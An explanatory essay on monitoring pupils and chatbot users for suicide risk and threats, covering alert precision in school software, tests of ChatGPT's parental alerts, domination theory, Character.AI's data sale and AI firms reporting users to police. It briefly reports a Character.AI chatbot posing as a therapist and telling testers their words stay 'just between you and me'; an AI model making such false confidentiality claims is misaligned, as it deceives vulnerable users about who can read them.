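To choose between them, a designer should look at the alerts that each step adds. Moving from strict to middle adds 600 true alerts and 8,982 false ones, so about 6 per cent of the added alerts are true. That is just above the 5 per cent threshold, but well below the 19 per cent threshold that applies when each alert reduces trust somewhat. Moving from middle to broad finds another 140 people in danger but adds 39,920 false alarms. Only about one in 290 of those added alerts is true, which is below both thresholds.

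With *D* at 3, human review makes the middle setting do more good than harm. Without review, its 11,780 alerts bring benefits of 36,000 and harm of about 45,300. After review, the remaining 2,708 alerts bring benefits of 34,200 and harm of about 9,100. That is also better than using the strict setting without review, although these figures leave out the reviewers' wages and the privacy lost when they read the messages.

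### Alert figures from schools

Some American school districts have released figures on the alerts they receive, and the clearest come from Lawrence, Kansas, where pupils have sued over the monitoring. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that the monitoring software Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework. One pupil set off an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The head teacher's office called in members of a photography class over suspected nudity in their pictures, but the pupils' own copies showed none. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms.

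A precision of about a third is better than the 15 per cent in the example, but the two figures measure different things. Gaggle also looks for problems, such as bullying, that are far more common than suicidal emergencies, and an official who calls an alert a real issue may mean only that it deserved a conversation. Officials can also wrongly dismiss an alert. Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reports that the district has since replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, so the district's figures may not describe what happens there now.

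Between October 2023 and October 2024, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in the Vancouver, Washington, school district, about 10 per cent of its enrolment. At the district's School of Arts and Academics, it flagged about one in four. The rate may be higher there because pupils write more fiction, or because more of them are in trouble. In unredacted records the district released, the Associated Press, working with the Seattle Times, found many serious alerts, but an essay on the importance of consent and a silly chat between friends had also triggered false alarms.

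The share of pupils flagged, 10 per cent, is smaller than the share of American high school students who say they have seriously considered suicide, so the figure alone isn't enough to show that the software flags too many. If it flags the wrong pupils, it could be flagging too many and still missing most of those who need help.

Polk County, Florida, has more than 100,000 pupils, and its school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. That is roughly one a year for every 800 pupils, a far lower rate than in Vancouver. Such a large difference probably has more to do with which alerts each district counts than with the pupils. According to Lurye, the Polk County alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets the authorities order a mental health examination for someone who poses a risk to themselves or others.

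About one alert in seven therefore led to the most drastic response short of arrest. An examination shows only that somebody thought the danger was serious. The published figures don't include what the examiners found, so we can't tell how many of the 72 cases were emergencies that the software caught. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember these examinations as traumatic and damaging. Any false alarms among the 72 could therefore have done serious harm.

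### Whether a harmless alert does any good

Schools reply that even a false alarm can start a useful conversation. Chele Pierce, a counsellor at Vancouver's Skyview High School, said that alerts let her meet pupils she might not have met otherwise and build relationships with them. A former superintendent near Seattle described a middle school pupil, possibly a victim of trafficking, who asked for help by writing messages that the pupil knew staff would read through the monitoring software Gaggle.

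Pierce makes a good point, which suggests that *C* is small when the person who responds is kind and has time. But it can't be the main justification for sending false alarms. If a chat with a counsellor benefits pupils who aren't in danger, the school could invite them at random, without reading anything they wrote. A girl called in because of her short story also learns that somebody at school is reading her fiction. One Vancouver pupil in that position said she was glad the school was being safe, but thought it could be "a bit much".

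Alerts also take up staff time that other pupils need. Vancouver's contract with Gaggle cost $328,036 for three school years, roughly the cost of one extra counsellor, according to the Associated Press. Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, an American research organisation, pointed out that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention if a school has too few counsellors to respond.

### What nobody has measured

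RAND researchers reviewed the evidence on school monitoring for a 2023 report and found very little on either benefits or risks. Their essay *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (RAND, 2024), also published in Time, reports that no study had followed up flagged pupils to find out how many were really at risk, counted the at-risk pupils whom the programs missed, or recorded what happened to pupils after an alert. In RAND's *Equity and Social Policy* (2024), Jessica Welburn Paige, a lead author of the report, said there was "limited systematic evidence" that the programs work. The American Academy of Pediatrics reached a similar view in January 2025.

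K-12 Dive reports that school staff and health care providers told the researchers about pupils at imminent risk of suicide whom the software had identified and the school's other programmes would have missed. These cases show that the software detects some pupils at risk, but they don't show what share it detects, because staff remember the pupils they found and may never learn about the others.

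Precision is easier to measure than sensitivity. A district that records what became of each alert can calculate it, as the Lawrence data show, although Lurye found that companies do not disclose their false alarm rates. Measuring sensitivity requires finding emergencies among people who set off no alert. In the example with a million users, the unreviewed software leaves 988,220 people unflagged, and 200 of them are in danger. Researchers who interviewed 5,000 of them at random would expect to find about one person in danger. It would be much cheaper to start from known emergencies, such as pupils treated in hospital after a suicide attempt, and check how many had set off an alert beforehand.

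The errors may also affect some groups more than others. A 2023 study cited by RAND found that school monitoring programs consistently flagged material about race, gender and sexual orientation, including searches about Malcolm X and the Gay Men's Chorus of Washington. Even if a district's overall precision is tolerable, most of its alerts about gay pupils could be false alarms, which may also do more harm to those pupils than to others.

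### Tests of ChatGPT's alerts

Outsiders can measure some of a chatbot's misses by posing as teenagers in danger. Testers from Common Sense Media did this in two ways.

In the first test, testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account. They played four characters aged 13 to 17, whose troubles were suicidal thoughts, self-harm, restricted eating and purging. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert, although all of them included explicit disclosures.

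The second test used a long series of prompts on mental health. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August, the testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from an account registered to a 13-year-old. The linked parent received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first disclosure of a crisis. After the launch, the testers sent 450 prompts from a different account and again received two alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating. Each arrived within an hour of the testing on that topic. OpenAI sent no further alerts as the conversations continued, and neither message showed when the worrying chat had taken place.

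Counting the two alerts as two successes in 990 attempts would understate the system's performance. Child psychiatrists had judged that 541 of the 990 prompts, and 251 of the 450, called for a crisis resource such as a hotline number, which takes less serious grounds than telling a parent. An alert is also about a person rather than a prompt, and a parent would probably not want a separate one for each of the 541. If each series is treated as a test of one imaginary teenager, the parent was eventually notified in both. The long delays in the first series and the lack of alerts on the new accounts are more worrying.

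OpenAI says new accounts wait about three hours before alerts can go out, and it has since added this to its help pages. A company representative told Tech Times UK that the delay applies only to the initial linking, while OpenAI checks the parent's identity, and that it is often much shorter. The checks are meant to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. OpenAI says it has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once the accounts are linked.

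Common Sense Media then checked its records and found that some of the accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion, but its published assessment doesn't include the number in each group, which greatly affects what can be concluded from the lack of alerts. Suppose there were 12 accounts, all fully linked. Even if each had a 22 per cent chance of producing an alert, the testers would see no alerts about one time in twenty, so the true rate is probably lower than that. If only four had finished linking, a monitor that caught half of all such cases would still produce no alerts one time in sixteen.

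OpenAI's reply therefore reasonably answers part of the test, but it doesn't explain what happened with the accounts that had been linked for longer, or easily account for a three-day delay. The linking period also leaves a gap in protection. A mother who links the accounts on the evening she first fears for her son may assume that the alerts are already working.

All four alerts came from accounts with weeks of worrying conversations, so the testers suspect that alerts depend more on such a history than on how serious any one conversation is. That would fit the results, though OpenAI hasn't published the rule. Reviewers may also have seen some of the new chats and taken them for tests.

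### How one system can over-alert and miss

When a designer changes the setting on a given piece of software, reducing one kind of error increases the other, as in the table. But poor software can do badly at both, whatever the setting, so a monitor that sends too many false alarms may still miss many emergencies.

False alarms and missed emergencies both happen when the software responds to something only loosely related to danger. A pupil's essay on Sylvia Plath may mention suicide on every page, while a boy who has decided to kill himself writes only that his friend can keep the guitar. Software that scores alarming words will rank the essay above the message. If the school sets the threshold low enough to flag the message, it will also flag every essay on Plath, so adjusting the threshold cannot prevent both errors. The remedy is better information, such as what kind of document the pupil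 is writing or what he wrote last week.

A rule based on a user's history would make different mistakes. It could avoid sending an alert about the girl who writes one grim poem, but send alerts about a teenager who spends months on a horror novel. It would also be slow to respond to someone who had used ChatGPT only for homework until the night she wrote that she wanted to die.

ChatGPT's replies to the testers show both errors. Here ChatGPT was referring users to help rather than alerting a parent, but both tasks require identifying who needs help. After the August launch, it offered no crisis resource in more than a quarter of the cases where the psychiatrists thought one was warranted. On prompts about depression, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63 to 3 per cent. Yet it offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none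 of which called for one.

False alarms can also cause misses, because people stop paying attention. In the example, the unreviewed system flags 1,800 people in danger and the reviewed one flags 1,710. Because 85 per cent of the unreviewed alerts are wrong, the people who receive them may start to ignore some. If they ignore even one in ten, while the recipients of reviewed alerts act on all of theirs, the unreviewed system gets help to only 1,620 people, 90 fewer than the reviewed one.

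A monitor can also directly block requests for help. *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (Lawrence Journal-World, 2025) reports that the pupils suing the district allege Gaggle often intercepted messages asking teachers or counsellors for help. A Vancouver counsellor who thinks Gaggle is good at catching self-harm told the Associated Press that pupils find a workaround once they know it is flagging them. A school may then see fewer true alerts and conclude that its pupils are doing better.

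Even a correct alert helps only if someone responds well. Schools in Owasso, Oklahoma, received close to 1,000 Gaggle alerts in the 2023–24 school year, including 281 about suicide and 168 about harassment. That same year, a pupil at Owasso High School died by suicide after relentless bullying. Federal investigators later found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to reports of sexual harassment that some families had made directly to the school.

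## When protection becomes control

An alert that someone is in danger gives the person who receives it power over her as well as a chance to help. Suppose a father gets an alert about his seventeen-year-old daughter. If he asks how she is and drives her to a counsellor, that is *care*, which means attending to her needs for her own sake. If he checks on her every evening for a month, ready to step in if she gets worse, that is *oversight*. If he threatens to take her phone unless she drops a friend he blames, that is *control*, because he is using what he knows to decide what she does.

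*Domination* is a position that one person holds over another, whereas care, oversight and control are things people do. The father dominates his daughter if he can read her messages, ban her friends or send her away to school whenever he likes and nobody can stop him, even if he never does any of these things.

### Power that nobody uses

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit developed this idea in *Republicanism* (1997). For Pettit, one person dominates another when he can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to take account of the other's interests or opinions. His example is a slave whose kind master never stops him from doing what he wants. The slave is free on the more familiar view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. Pettit considers him dominated because he lives as he likes only with the master's permission, which the master could withdraw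 tomorrow.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, a slave whose master will almost certainly never interfere has lost little freedom. Pettit answers that a slave could then make himself freer by flattering his master into a good mood, which is absurd because having to flatter someone is part of being unfree. This answer works well for slavery, where the master's power covers everything, but it is less clear how much a narrow power matters if its holder hardly ever uses it.

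Pettit also thinks that people can interfere with someone without dominating him. In one of his examples, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If the man asks for the key one night and the friend refuses to return it until the next, the friend is following terms that the man set and can change. The gambler's sister is in the same position while she keeps to the two-day delay he asked for, but she starts to dominate him if nothing he says could ever make her stop.

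### Whether an unaccountable monitor dominates its users

A company that scans conversations can alert a parent or the police, close an account and keep the record for years. It also sets the grounds for these actions and can add to them later, as OpenAI did with its parental alerts. If users can't find out the rules, challenge a decision or stop the monitoring, the company can interfere in their lives more or less at will. The company then dominates them, on Pettit's view, even if every report it has made was wise.

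This argument is harder to refute than the self-defeat argument because it doesn't need evidence that monitored people write less freely. In the case of the stranger who secretly reads a woman's writing for a year, the argument also adds that he could have used what he read against her whenever he chose, even though he never did.

Unlike slaves, a company's customers are free to leave. This limits the company's power and makes the argument weaker for adults who have good alternatives. But a user who leaves doesn't take back what she has already written, and a pupil can't leave her school account.

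The argument also seems to condemn all parenting, because it treats holding power over someone who can't contest it as always wrong. Parents search bedrooms, choose schools and move the family abroad, and a four-year-old can't contest any of it.

Pettit's defenders can answer that authority may be wide and still have limits. The law forbids parents to beat or neglect a child, relatives and teachers can challenge them, and their authority ends when the child grows up. This reply only partly succeeds, because those checks are much better at catching cruelty than snooping. A court is unlikely, for example, to stop a father from reading his daughter's messages every night.

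The philosopher Anca Gheaus accepts that conclusion in "Child-rearing With Minimal Domination" (2021). Gheaus argues that parenting as we know it dominates children, that removing the domination completely would sacrifice too much of value, and that we should therefore reduce it as far as we can. That seems right, and it leaves a company that monitors adults with less of an excuse than a parent, because its users aren't immature and it could answer to them without damaging anything like the bond between parent and child.

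### Five tests

If protection becomes domination when nobody can check the protector's power, the way to judge a monitor is to look for the checks. Five questions help:

1. Does the purpose stay fixed? A watcher who can add new purposes as he goes along is close to being able to interfere at will.
2. Can the user see what the watcher does, and contest it? She can't object to a decision she never hears about.
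3. Does the power end? Otherwise she remains subject to it after the danger has passed.
4. Who benefits? A watcher who gains from watching has a reason to do more of it than the user needs.
5. Does anyone punish the user for what the monitor finds? If so, the watcher can use an offer of help to control her.

Monitors will usually pass some tests and fail others, and a failure doesn't necessarily make the monitoring wrong. The ability to contest decisions probably matters most, since users who have it can also object when the monitoring changes purpose or goes on too long. Punishment is more a sign of control than of domination, because a fair court can punish someone without having arbitrary power over her.

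### Parents and partners

Suppose a mother installs a monitoring app because a strange man has been messaging her thirteen-year-old son. She tells the boy about it, looks only at messages from people she doesn't know, and agrees to reconsider in the summer. She passes all five tests fairly easily. By spring she also uses the app to check whether he has finished his homework, and when it shows that he lied about where he was on Friday, she grounds him. The punishment may be fair, but she found the lie with a tool he had accepted for a different reason, and he may well decide that his safety was only a pretext.

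Adult partners have no such authority over each other, so a man who wants to monitor his partner for her protection needs her consent. Many couples share their locations, perhaps because one of them walks home late. Each can see where the other is, but they still have unequal power if the man owns the flat or the woman is afraid of his temper.

When a woman shares her location with her partner, a good test is to ask what would happen if she stopped without giving a reason. If he would wonder whether her phone had died, the arrangement is probably harmless. If he would shout at her or refuse to speak for two days, she can't really withdraw her consent, and he is controlling her even if he first asked out of concern. Controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner has been a crime in England and Wales since 2015, and tracking someone's movements can be part of it.

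### Schools

School monitoring is often hard for families to see or contest. In *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*, by The Seattle Times and The Associated Press, parents said their child's school either hadn't disclosed the software or had buried the notice in long technology forms. Some schools refuse to let families opt out. Tim Reiland, a father in Owasso, Oklahoma, tried and failed to get the district to exempt his children from Gaggle.

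Supporters of monitoring say that a school computer isn't the place for unlimited self-exploration, and a school can reasonably set rules for its own equipment. But this argument justifies telling pupils what not to write there, which is different from watching them for their own protection.

Unlike companies, public schools answer to boards that voters can lobby. When Durham Public Schools in North Carolina tried the monitoring software Gaggle, an advocate for LGBTQ+ pupils reported that an alert about self-harm had led a pupil's family to learn that the pupil was LGBTQ+. Another pupil described losing trust in teachers. The board decided that the software wasn't worth the damage to pupils' relationships with adults and voted to stop using it, but the vote came too late to protect the first pupil's privacy.

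*Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) describes how editors of a high school newspaper in Lawrence, Kansas, spent months asking administrators to stop Gaggle from scanning their reporting. The administrators agreed to exempt student journalists, but the students say the district never honoured the exemption. In August 2025, nine current and former students sued, alleging that the surveillance violated their privacy and the freedom of the press.

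The district then switched to ManagedMethods without announcing it. When student journalists requested the contracts and internal messages about the change, they waited months for meaningful answers. A federal judge, Kathryn Vratil, found that the district had not acted in good faith. The court ordered the district to hand over the documents and, in the summer of 2026, to pay more than $113,000 towards the students' legal fees because it had broken the state's open records law.

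The students have shown that young people can contest a monitor, but their success depended on a records law that doesn't generally give ChatGPT's users access to OpenAI's internal messages. The ruling was about documents. A jury trial set for January 2027 is due to consider whether the scanning itself was lawful, but some of the plaintiffs will have left school long before then. If pupils have to litigate for years to get an answer, they have only a weak check on the school's power.

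### Leaked and sold records

Monitors create records of people's worst moments, and those records can end up with someone who has no interest in protecting those people. In Vancouver, Washington, the school monitoring software Gaggle saved a screenshot of whatever set off each alert. Reporters from The Seattle Times and The Associated Press asked the school district what kinds of content the software flagged, and officials sent them links without realising that the links had no password. The reporters received almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, some of them about suicide attempts. The alerts may also have revealed to school officials that at least six pupils were gay, transgender or struggling with gender dysphoria.

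Gaggle has since started requiring a login to view screenshots, but only once they are 72 hours old. Until then, anyone with the link can open them. The company says staff who get an alert on their phones late at night need to be able to respond quickly. That is a sensible reason for easy access, but it means a pupil's privacy is weakest just after the crisis.

Records of users can also be sold. Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data. According to the states, the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The chats were linked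 to IP addresses and to the risk scores that Character.AI had given users it flagged. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have had to honor users' requests to delete their data.

The attorneys general said Character.AI had promised never to sell users' data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). A chatbot that posed as a therapist while consumer groups were testing it went further, saying, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). Yet the first offer for the platform, worth $10 million, depended on a court order allowing the chats to move without further consent from users (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

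Character.AI announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, on the grounds that the chats are moving with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts. It also says that under-18s' accounts and data will not transfer. The bankruptcy court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

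Excluding children is an important protection, and the states' objections may have helped secure it. But it may not cover someone who confided in a chatbot at sixteen and is now nineteen, or a child who gave a false date of birth. Many adults will be glad to keep their characters and conversations, but they had no say in who would own their risk scores or how a new owner might use them.

*Function creep* is the use of data or powers for something other than the purpose that justified them. A clear example would be a company scoring users to get them help, and a buyer then using the scores to decide which customers were worth keeping. Nobody has reported such a plan in connection with Smirks and Pangs, but users would have little power to prevent this use of their scores.

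### Reports to the police

The harshest consequences of AI monitoring so far have come when companies reported users to the police. On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing the arrest record, that Anthropic's software flagged the messages and human reviewers passed them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used AI like a "diary".

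Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counted this as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August. Another followed in November, when a man in his forties in Namyangju, South Korea, annoyed by Claude's answers, threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. According to Moon (2026), in *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude*, Anthropic told the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help, and the police traced him through his IP address. Officers searched his flat for explosives on 2 December, eight days after the message, with a tactical unit on standby. They found nothing, and he told them he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke.

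Moon wrote that day that the police were still considering whether a threat made only to a chatbot could be a crime. The police had closed the case by the next day, according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026).

The same legal question matters in Florida. McArthur (2022), in *Felony or free speech*, quotes the state's law on written threats, which applied to threats sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". A message to Claude might count, partly because Anthropic's staff can read it, whereas a sentence in a hidden paper diary presumably wouldn't. If a court agrees, the monitoring will have helped turn a private outburst into a crime. Officers have also used the law against children who needed an adult to talk to them more than a criminal charge. By late 2022, they had used it to arrest at least two dozen children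 in Lee County in under three years.

These reports are only partly function creep. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company looks for people who use Claude for fraud, cyberattacks and weapons, and shares intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. Reporting a threat of violence fits that purpose. Anthropic never offered to keep the woman's conversations private, though she may have thought of Claude as a diary.

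The purpose is still rather broad. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people "or to property". That could cover an angry message about smashing up a former employer's office. In the Korean case, Anthropic was also the target of the threat, so it had a stake in the decision whether to report him. Neither user seems to have had a chance to explain before the police arrived. The woman can contest the charge in court, but she has no obvious way to contest Anthropic's decision to report her.

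Chat records also reach the courts in other ways. The Washington Post found at least 12 American criminal or civil cases in two years that used chatbot conversations as evidence, according to 环球时报's *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026). This use is closer to function creep, since people have those conversations for other reasons. But a judge can decide what evidence to admit and the other side can challenge it, so this power is less arbitrary than a company's.

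### The case for reporting

Companies also get blamed when they stay silent. In February 2026, a mass shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, points out that OpenAI staff had known about the shooter's ChatGPT conversations, which had gone to human review months earlier. OpenAI had banned the account but judged that the danger was not imminent and credible enough to tell the police. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting, but it is still hard to defend the company's silence to a bereaved parent.

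Therapists have long faced the same choice. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. If a professional bound by confidentiality must sometimes act, a company without that duty can hardly claim that it must never act. But a therapist has usually met the patient and can ask what he meant, while a company's reviewer may have only a few angry messages.

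The Florida report seems defensible on this basis. The woman allegedly named a nearby target and then mentioned a new gun, and a reviewer would have taken a serious risk by ignoring that. The Korean report is more doubtful, since the man was on the other side of the Pacific and plainly annoyed with the software. But according to the Chinese report, he also threatened to send explosives by courier, so the distance is less reassuring.

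The pressure on companies may push them towards reporting too much. Suppose that for society as a whole, missing a real attack is 99 times as bad as sending the police to someone harmless. By the formula for alerts, the police should hear about any threat with more than a 1 in 100 chance of being real. But the company's own threshold depends on its own costs:

*p* > *f* ÷ (*L* + *f*)

Here *p* is the chance that the threat is real, *f* is the company's loss from a needless report, and *L* is its loss from staying silent about a real attack. A needless report mostly hurts the person who opens the door to armed officers, not the company, so *f* is small. If *L* is 9,999 times *f*, the company will report threats with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real. At that threshold, the police would visit 9,999 harmless people for each dangerous one, instead of 99.

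If nobody would learn that a company had known about an attacker, *L* would be small, and the fear of losing customers might instead lead the company to report too little. Giving people a way to complain about needless reports would raise *f*, and investigating a company's silence after an attack would raise *L*. Both measures would hold the company responsible for more of the harm its decisions cause.

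### Protecting users and protecting other people

The tests apply differently when a company reports a threat against somebody else, which the harm principle allows it to do without the user's consent. Punishment is a bad sign when the purpose is to help the user, but it may be appropriate for someone who really planned to shoot a deputy, if a court has heard her side.

The same words can call for support or for police involvement. A woman who writes about attacking a sheriff's office might be dangerous, desperate or just venting in what she thinks of as a diary. The company might direct her to a crisis line if it treats her as a user in distress, but she may end up with a criminal record if it treats her as a threat. Some people need both responses, such as a man who writes that he will kill his manager and then himself. The danger to the manager can justify calling the police at once. If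 the man had threatened only himself, a call from a friend or a counsellor might help him more than a visit from armed officers.

Keeping the two purposes apart also limits what a company should do with anything else the monitor finds. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot that she wants to die and mentions the pills she bought from a classmate. If the company has read her messages to keep her alive, it shouldn't also report her for buying the pills. The police will then miss some offences. Hospitals accept much the same result when they treat an overdose without reporting the patient for possessing the drug.

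## Designing a monitor that respects its users

Before that girl writes anything, the company has largely decided whether it will report her pills. Its designers choose what the software looks for, who sees the results and what those people may do with them. In the safety apps sold to families, designers have mostly made these choices to suit parents.

### What safety apps offer

Wisniewski, Ghosh and colleagues installed 75 Android apps meant to keep teenagers safe online and recorded what each could do (*Parental Control vs. Teen Self-Regulation*, 2017). They found 42 different features, which appeared 382 times across the apps. Some features let parents exert control, for example by reading messages or blocking websites. Others support self-regulation by helping teenagers track their own behaviour, resist an impulse or deal with a risk. Parental control accounted for 89 per cent of the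 382 instances and self-regulation for 11 per cent.

Fifteen apps had a panic button for teenagers, but only one let teenagers negotiate the rules with their parents. Apps that monitored an activity usually showed parents everything. For any given activity, no more than 3 per cent of the apps gave parents only a summary, such as the number of texts sent. The makers of TeenSafe Child told buyers that its bad reviews came from monitored children and were "proof that TeenSafe works".

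The review counted features and didn't test whether they protected anyone, but it shows that designers had rarely tried anything except surveillance and blocking. One exception was ReThink, an app created by a 15-year-old that looks for hurtful wording in a message as a teenager types it. The app reads a great deal of what the teenager writes but doesn't send it to a parent.

In 2020, some of the same researchers tested an app that shows parents less. *Circle of Trust*, by Ghosh, Hughes and Wisniewski, describes an Android app of the same name that monitors a child's text messages. Parent and child negotiate which of the child's contacts to trust. The parent can read every message exchanged with anyone else. For trusted contacts, the parent sees only the messages that the software flags as risky, plus a summary of how many there were and how positive they sounded. The child also has a dashboard.

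Seventeen parent-child pairs, with children aged 9 to 17, compared Circle of Trust with an ordinary app that sends parents every text. Both parents and children found Circle of Trust less invasive, expected it to harm trust less and were more willing to use it. The children's average willingness score was 2.33 for the ordinary app and 3.24 for Circle of Trust, close to their parents' score of 3.20 for the ordinary app.

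Neither group rated the app significantly better at dealing with online risks or at helping children monitor themselves. Only eight pairs then installed it on their own phones, for a session of about two hours, so the study couldn't test whether it made anyone safer. The app flagged swearing and explicit pictures, so it could easily have missed a calmly worded plan for suicide.

Participants also objected to the default setting. Every contact started out untrusted, so a parent who had just installed the app could read the previous two weeks of messages before the family had negotiated anything. In response, the researchers planned to have families sort the contacts first. Some parents of younger children, and some of the children, preferred the ordinary app. One father of a ten-year-old thought families might switch when the child was about 15.

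### What parents and experts want from chatbots

Driscoll and colleagues showed 24 parents a dozen invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot, including one about bypassing a school's firewall. Twenty parents wanted alerts about worrying chats, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries. Parents of younger children were more likely to ask for transcripts. How much parents wanted to see depended more on the child than on the subject.

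For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, researchers showed real Character.AI conversations to eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology. A single mention of self-harm was often enough for a parent to call a conversation high-risk, while the experts looked for repetition or escalation. Many parents wanted to be told about sex, drugs and bullying as well as crises, and one wanted an alert "even if it's the most minor conversation". Most experts would involve parents only in a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm. Both groups thought an alert should give some context and advice on starting a conversation, rather than a raw transcript.

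They also disagreed about values. When a chatbot affirms a teenager's same-sex attraction, experts may see the reply as supportive, while a conservative parent may see it as harmful. The researchers suggest letting families adjust the safeguards to their own values. That works for rules about bedtime or swearing, but it would also let a parent set the monitor to report what a child most needs to keep private. An operator that offers such settings should therefore set some limits that no parent can change.

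Neither study interviewed teenagers. The nearest evidence comes from research on other media, which the American Academy of Pediatrics summarises in its advice to families. In a survey of 945 young people aged 10 to 18, those whose parents monitored them in ways that supported their independence were more open about what they did online, and those with controlling parents hid more. The Academy notes that much of this research can't show whether the parenting or the children's behaviour came first. It recommends giving 14- to 17-year-olds more independence and a say in the rules. Some of the children who tried Circle of Trust said they would move to another messaging service if their parents installed the ordinary app, and chatbot users can also switch services.

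### What the monitor reads and keeps

A chatbot has to process every message anyway, so its designer must decide what else to do with the messages. A monitor could build a lasting profile of each user's moods, or it could look only for signs of serious danger and discard the result when it finds none. The narrow scan is better because there is then no record for anyone to leak, sell or subpoena.

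A monitor with no memory can miss some dangers that show up only over time. If a boy's messages grow slightly darker each week, it may never respond. A reasonable compromise is to keep danger scores, without the text, for perhaps 30 days. Where the law requires an operator to keep conversations for longer, as California's will after some alerts, the operator can limit access to people who need them for that purpose.

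An operator should also rule out using safety records for advertising, discipline or product development. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* sets a similar limit for the people whom adult users name as contacts. It says that OpenAI uses their details only to run and secure the feature, though it may share them where the law requires it or to protect people's safety. Users' danger scores are far more sensitive than a friend's telephone number and should have at least the same protection. This limit would slow improvements to the software, because engineers would have to train it on conversations from people who had agreed to that use.

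### Who hears about it

The best person to alert is usually someone the user has chosen, because she knows who is likely to respond well and has agreed to that person's involvement. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact works this way for adults, but users have to know the feature exists to choose a contact. An NPR reporter who used ChatGPT had never received a message about it. When a colleague set up a new account and asked the chatbot about the feature by voice, it suggested that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

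Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said that ideally everyone would be offered the feature before any emergency. People in support groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside had asked for something similar that they could set up while thinking clearly. The feature is least useful to people who can't think of a contact to choose. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted that the feature would reach people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, since they often believe they are a burden.

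Trusted Contact also allows only one contact, who may be asleep or abroad. According to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*, it can take a week to remove a contact who has changed their mind, so an alert might go to someone who no longer wants the job. Two contacts would be safer, but a second person would then learn about the user's crisis.

Letting teenagers choose is riskier. A 14-year-old might name the 25-year-old who is grooming her. Requiring a parent's approval would give an abusive parent a veto. It would be better to let the teenager pick from adults a school counsellor or doctor can vouch for, such as an aunt or a teacher. This takes effort, and some teenagers will have no such adult.

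### What triggers a response

Parents tend to react to single events and experts to patterns, and a monitor needs to do both. It should respond at once to a stated plan to die tonight, but treat a vague remark about being tired of everything as a warning sign only if the user keeps making similar ones. It should also require stronger evidence before involving the police than before alerting a friend.

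Before anyone else gets involved, the chatbot can ask what the user means, as the Alongside school chatbot does. Fourteen of the 24 parents Driscoll and colleagues interviewed wanted a chatbot to clarify the child's intention.

A trained person should then review anything that might lead to an outside alert. OpenAI tries to review alerts to trusted contacts in under an hour, but many suicidal crises develop faster than that, so the chat needs to offer support before the review is finished.

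### What the alert reveals

From the sample alert on OpenAI's help page, a trusted contact learns that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern. The alert includes a request to reach out and a warning that the system may have misread the conversation, but no quotations. This is close to the right amount of detail, since the contact needs to know how to help and can ask the user for the rest.

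If an alert leaves out what the user said, the recipient can't tell a plan for tonight from a passing thought. Including when the conversation took place and how urgent the reviewer thinks the danger is would help without exposing what she said. The user could also add a sentence of her own, such as "please come round, but don't ring Mum".

A summary isn't always more private than a transcript. Circle of Trust made a word cloud of the objects in a child's pictures so that parents wouldn't need to see the pictures. Families rated it the worst of the app's features. A weekly list of topics could reveal a pregnancy or a change of religion in a single word, without the surrounding conversation a parent would need to make sense of it.

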